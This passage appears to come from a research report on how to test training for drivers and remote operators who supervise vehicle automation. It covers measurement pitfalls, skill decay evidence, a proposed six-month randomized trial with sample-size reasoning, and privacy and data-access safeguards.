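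Scores on the final RAPT test had almost no correlation with later crashes (−0.025). Other hazard perception tests predict crashes better. Besides the Queensland results described earlier, a report from the US road safety agency NHTSA cites research in which scores on a hazard prediction test correlated with drivers' self-reported crashes. RAPT may have done worse because it tested people on the same nine situations it had just taught, so a high score may partly reflect memory of the photographs. A supervisor course with a built-in quiz could have the same flaw, so its designers would need to check whether quiz scores correlate with outcomes on the road.

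### Measures that can mislead

Trust questionnaires may be a poor guide to how people use a machine, though many trials rely on them because they are inexpensive. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flying tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. The aviators answered one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after each five-minute run. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation. They automated target tracking more often than communications, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when they were busy.

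A study of only 17 people is a weak test, because even a correlation of 0.45 between scores on the first questionnaire and use of the automation would not have been statistically significant. But a trial that reports only lower trust after training still does not show that people supervise differently.

Time spent using automation is also an imperfect measure. The aviators used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They might not have noticed the difference, or they might have thought both were good enough. They didn't find the work any less demanding when they used automation more, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that they were still monitoring it. A person who leaves automation on and checks it carefully is supervising well, so a trial needs to record checking as well as use.

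Mohammad, Kim and colleagues note in *Do I have it?* that many drivers misjudge what their car's automation can do. This may also make self-reports of driving less reliable, because a driver who is confused about which system does what may not be able to tell a researcher after a crash whether the automation was on.

Experiments about failures also make people expect failures. Liang and colleagues gave each driver nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the session began. The researchers excluded 16 takeovers because the driver had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press a button. Excluding these makes sense in a study of responses to an alarm, but a study of silent failures should keep early interventions in the data and count how many were unnecessary.

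People can experience their first automation failure only once, so a driver who faces one in a simulator a week after training can no longer be used for a fair test of surprise at six months.

The choice of comparison group affects what a trial can show. In the California trial, untrained drivers spent only five to ten minutes at the computer, so any benefit of RAPT could have come from the extra time trained drivers spent thinking about danger rather than from the course's content. Giving the untrained group an equally long course on another subject would control for this. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) found that drivers trained on adaptive cruise control knew more about the system and kept better track of what it was doing than a control group. But a manufacturer deciding whether to replace its current tutorial needs a comparison with that tutorial, even if the new course takes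 longer.

People who volunteer for a study of road safety are probably more interested in the subject than the average car buyer, so they may learn more from a course. Or they may already be so careful that a course would make little difference.

### How quickly people forget

Most of the driver training trials tested people on the day they were trained, in one case after a five-minute break. Research on simulated industrial plants suggests that waiting even two weeks could change the results a great deal.

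*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a water treatment plant, a procedure of at least 13 steps. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour. A week after that, everyone tried to start the plant without help.

Among students who had no refresher, output in the first experiment fell from 337 litres at the end of training to 83 two weeks later, and in the third it fell from 490 to 44. These falls somewhat exaggerate forgetting, because the earlier figure came from each student's best of four attempts and the later one from a single attempt. But on the same measure, the output of students who had practised again in between fell much less in the first experiment, from 329 litres to 207.

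The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made in the final test, averaged across the three experiments. At the end of training, this share was about 20%.

| Refresher in the second week | Mistakes in the third week |
|---|---|
| Practice: started the plant four times with the manual | 32% |
| Skill test: started it once from memory | 49% |
| Written exercises on a computer | 48% |
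| None | 61% |

Practice worked best, but students in that group started the plant four times and those in the skill test group started it only once, so the extra repetition may explain the difference.

In the first experiment, the students were also supposed to monitor a tank by checking its level three times while starting the plant. Students without a refresher averaged 1.9 checks at the end of training but 0.3 two weeks later. The average for those who had practised again fell from 1.8 to 1.2. Perhaps students who had partly forgotten the procedure had no attention to spare for the tank. If so, supervisors whose manual skills have faded may also become worse at monitoring.

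An online refresher for drivers would probably look more like the written exercises, in which students filled in gaps, put steps in order and answered true-or-false questions. These exercises reduced mistakes overall, but in the second experiment, where the correct steps depended on a temperature reading, students who had done them produced almost nothing in the final test. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Kluge and Frank, found that written rehearsal and a knowledge test helped people remember what they had learned, but their skill still declined moderately. Drivers could therefore pass a quiz on their car's limits six months after a course even if they had become much worse at responding to those limits.

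Starting a plant differs from supervising a car because the students knew what to do and when, and the hard part was remembering the steps, whereas a driver has to notice that something is wrong. Frank and Kluge also warn that their results cover novices and gaps of weeks, not months or years. There is little evidence on professionals. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone tried out ways of measuring skill loss in military air traffic controllers, but with only five participants.

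Most longer studies of drivers have followed ordinary experience with a car rather than training. A fact sheet from AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, describes a study of people who had just bought cars with adaptive cruise control. Researchers tested the owners' understanding repeatedly over six months, then put them in a simulator with situations the system might not be able to handle. Carey reports in *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* that owners understood the system better after six months, but still less well than a group whose very strong understanding came partly from brief hands-on training. A few owners had also become overconfident.

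That result suggests that training works better than leaving people to learn by themselves, but it doesn't show how long the benefits last. Thomas and colleagues report that drivers trained with RAPT still looked at hazards more often a week later. They also cite a study in which another programme's effect on where drivers looked wore off over time.

The gap between trained and untrained drivers can also shrink because the untrained drivers catch up. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, drivers with ordinary exposure to a system needed four sessions to reach the understanding that others had after one session of targeted exposure. Testing both groups at one week and at six months can show whether the trained drivers forgot what they learned or the untrained drivers caught up.

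### A feasible trial

A manufacturer could run a useful trial with about 7,200 buyers of new Level 2 cars. Before delivery, every participant would complete short tests of working memory, attention and hazard perception. A computer would then randomly assign half of them to the manufacturer's standard tutorial and half to scenario training, such as the 40-clip course outlined earlier. If the budget allowed, adding a group that takes a placebo course of the same length would show whether the content of the scenario training matters.

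For the next six months, the cars would log when the automation was on, when the driver intervened and when a near miss occurred. The researchers would have to define a near miss before they saw any results, for example as emergency braking activating or the car coming within a second and a half of hitting something. With 3,600 people per group, the trial could detect a fall from 30% to 27% in the share of drivers with at least one near miss.

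Logged near misses per automated mile could fall even if trained drivers watched the road no better than before, because they might stop using the automation in rain and on winding roads. The main outcome should therefore be near misses across all driving, with or without automation. Reviewers who don't know which course a driver took could watch short clips from the outward-facing camera and judge whether each intervention was necessary.

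About 1,000 of the drivers would also visit a simulator. The researchers would tell them they were evaluating the car's displays and explain the real purpose afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve this deception. After half an hour of uneventful motorway driving, the car would fail to slow for a stopped vehicle. The car should also sometimes brake late but adequately, so that the researchers can count needless interventions.

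Half of these drivers would be tested after one week and the other half after six months, so that each driver is facing the simulated failure for the first time. Each test would include about 250 people from each training group, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share who collide. The drivers tested at one week could also return at six months. If they did better than the drivers tested for the first time at six months, the earlier simulated failure probably worked as a refresher.

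A company that employs remote operators could run a similar trial with fewer people, because each operator supervises for many hours and the company already records the work. But operators in the same control room talk to each other, so those who take the scenario course might pass on what they learned. Assigning whole control rooms to one course or the other would limit this, at a cost in sample size. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

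1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of operators in each room and ρ is how alike people in the same room are, from 0 to 1. With 50 operators per room and a ρ of only 0.02, the company would need almost twice as many people.

Neither version would be large enough to detect a modest fall in crashes. But if several manufacturers used the same definitions, researchers could combine their trials and keep counting crashes for years.

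### Does ability change the benefit of training?

Supervisors take ability tests because studying selection alone or training alone can't show how to combine the two. The table shows three invented cases in which the share of failures supervisors catch depends on their test scores and which course they took.

| | Low scorers, tutorial | High scorers, tutorial | Low scorers, scenario training | High scorers, scenario training |
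|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains equally | 40% | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Low scorers gain most | 40% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| High scorers gain most | 40% | 60% | 45% | 85% |

If half of the supervisors are low scorers, scenario training raises the average from 50% to 65% in every case. With the tutorial alone, high scorers are always 20 points ahead. Those two results can't distinguish the cases, which call for different policies. If low scorers gain most, an employer should train everyone and drop the test. If high scorers gain most, the test becomes more valuable once the employer offers training, but the course does little for the low scorers, who worry a licensing authority most. If everyone gains equally, the benefits of selecting and training add up, and the choice depends on their costs.

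A trial can distinguish these cases by fitting an equation with an interaction term:

performance = a + b × T + c × A + d × (T × A)

T is 1 for scenario training and 0 for the tutorial, and A is the person's ability in standard deviations above the average. The benefit of training for someone of average ability is b, and d is how much that benefit changes with each extra standard deviation of ability. A negative d means training helps low scorers more.

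Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting an average effect. A trial of about 210 people could detect a fall in simulated collisions from 59% to 40%. A trial would need about 840 people to detect that training helps low scorers by 19 percentage points more than high scorers, and more than 3,300 if that gap were half as large. Using exact test scores instead of splitting people into high and low scorers would cut the last two figures by about a third. With 1,000 drivers in the simulator, the trial could detect only a large interaction, though the vehicle logs might help detect smaller ones.

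The most direct evidence so far comes from Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Complex cognitive skill retention*. They trained 266 adults on a simulated chemical plant and gave 158 of them a refresher a week later. General mental ability had a small effect on how well people retained the skill, and people of low and high ability benefited equally from the refresher. This resembles the first case in the table. But with 266 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it tested refreshers for a procedure, not initial training in catching failures.

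Marina Klostermann, who co-wrote a review of research on skill loss, says in a news release from Ruhr University Bochum (2022) that people with more cognitive ability, motivation and experience are more likely to retain skills for a long time and apply them to new situations. If that holds for supervisors, an employer could use test scores to decide how often each person needs refresher training rather than to reject applicants.

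New car owners are better participants than professional operators for the part of the trial that tests whether the benefit of training depends on ability. A company that already hires by aptitude test will have few low scorers, so this effect would be hard to detect among its operators.

### Privacy, manufacturers' data and software updates

The logs would show where people drive and how often they look away from the road, and insurers or employers could want the ability scores. An independent organisation should hold the data, and nobody outside the research team should see an individual's results. To reduce the privacy risk, the car could send only counts and short clips around each event instead of a continuous recording. Anyone else who drives the car also needs to know about the recording, and the researchers must be able to separate those trips from the participant's.

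Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks them to join a study. A company should therefore promise in writing not to use the results for discipline or promotion, and let people withdraw without telling their manager.

Usually only the manufacturer can supply complete records of when its automation was on, but it may not want to publish evidence that its customers often come close to crashing. Before the trial starts, the researchers should secure access to the records and the right to publish whatever they find. They should also publicly register their main outcomes by then, so that neither side can later choose the most flattering one.

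Software updates will probably arrive during a six-month trial. An update might let the car brake for stopped vehicles at motorway speed, making part of the scenario course out of date. The comparison stays fair if both groups get the update on the same day. Alternating courses by week, as the California licensing offices did, would be riskier because buyers in one week might start with different software from buyers in the next.

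The cars should record the software version with every event so the researchers can compare results before and after each update. The simulator also has to behave like the software version in each participant's car. Otherwise, a driver who has correctly learned that the car now brakes for stopped vehicles would fail the six-month test for trusting it to do so.
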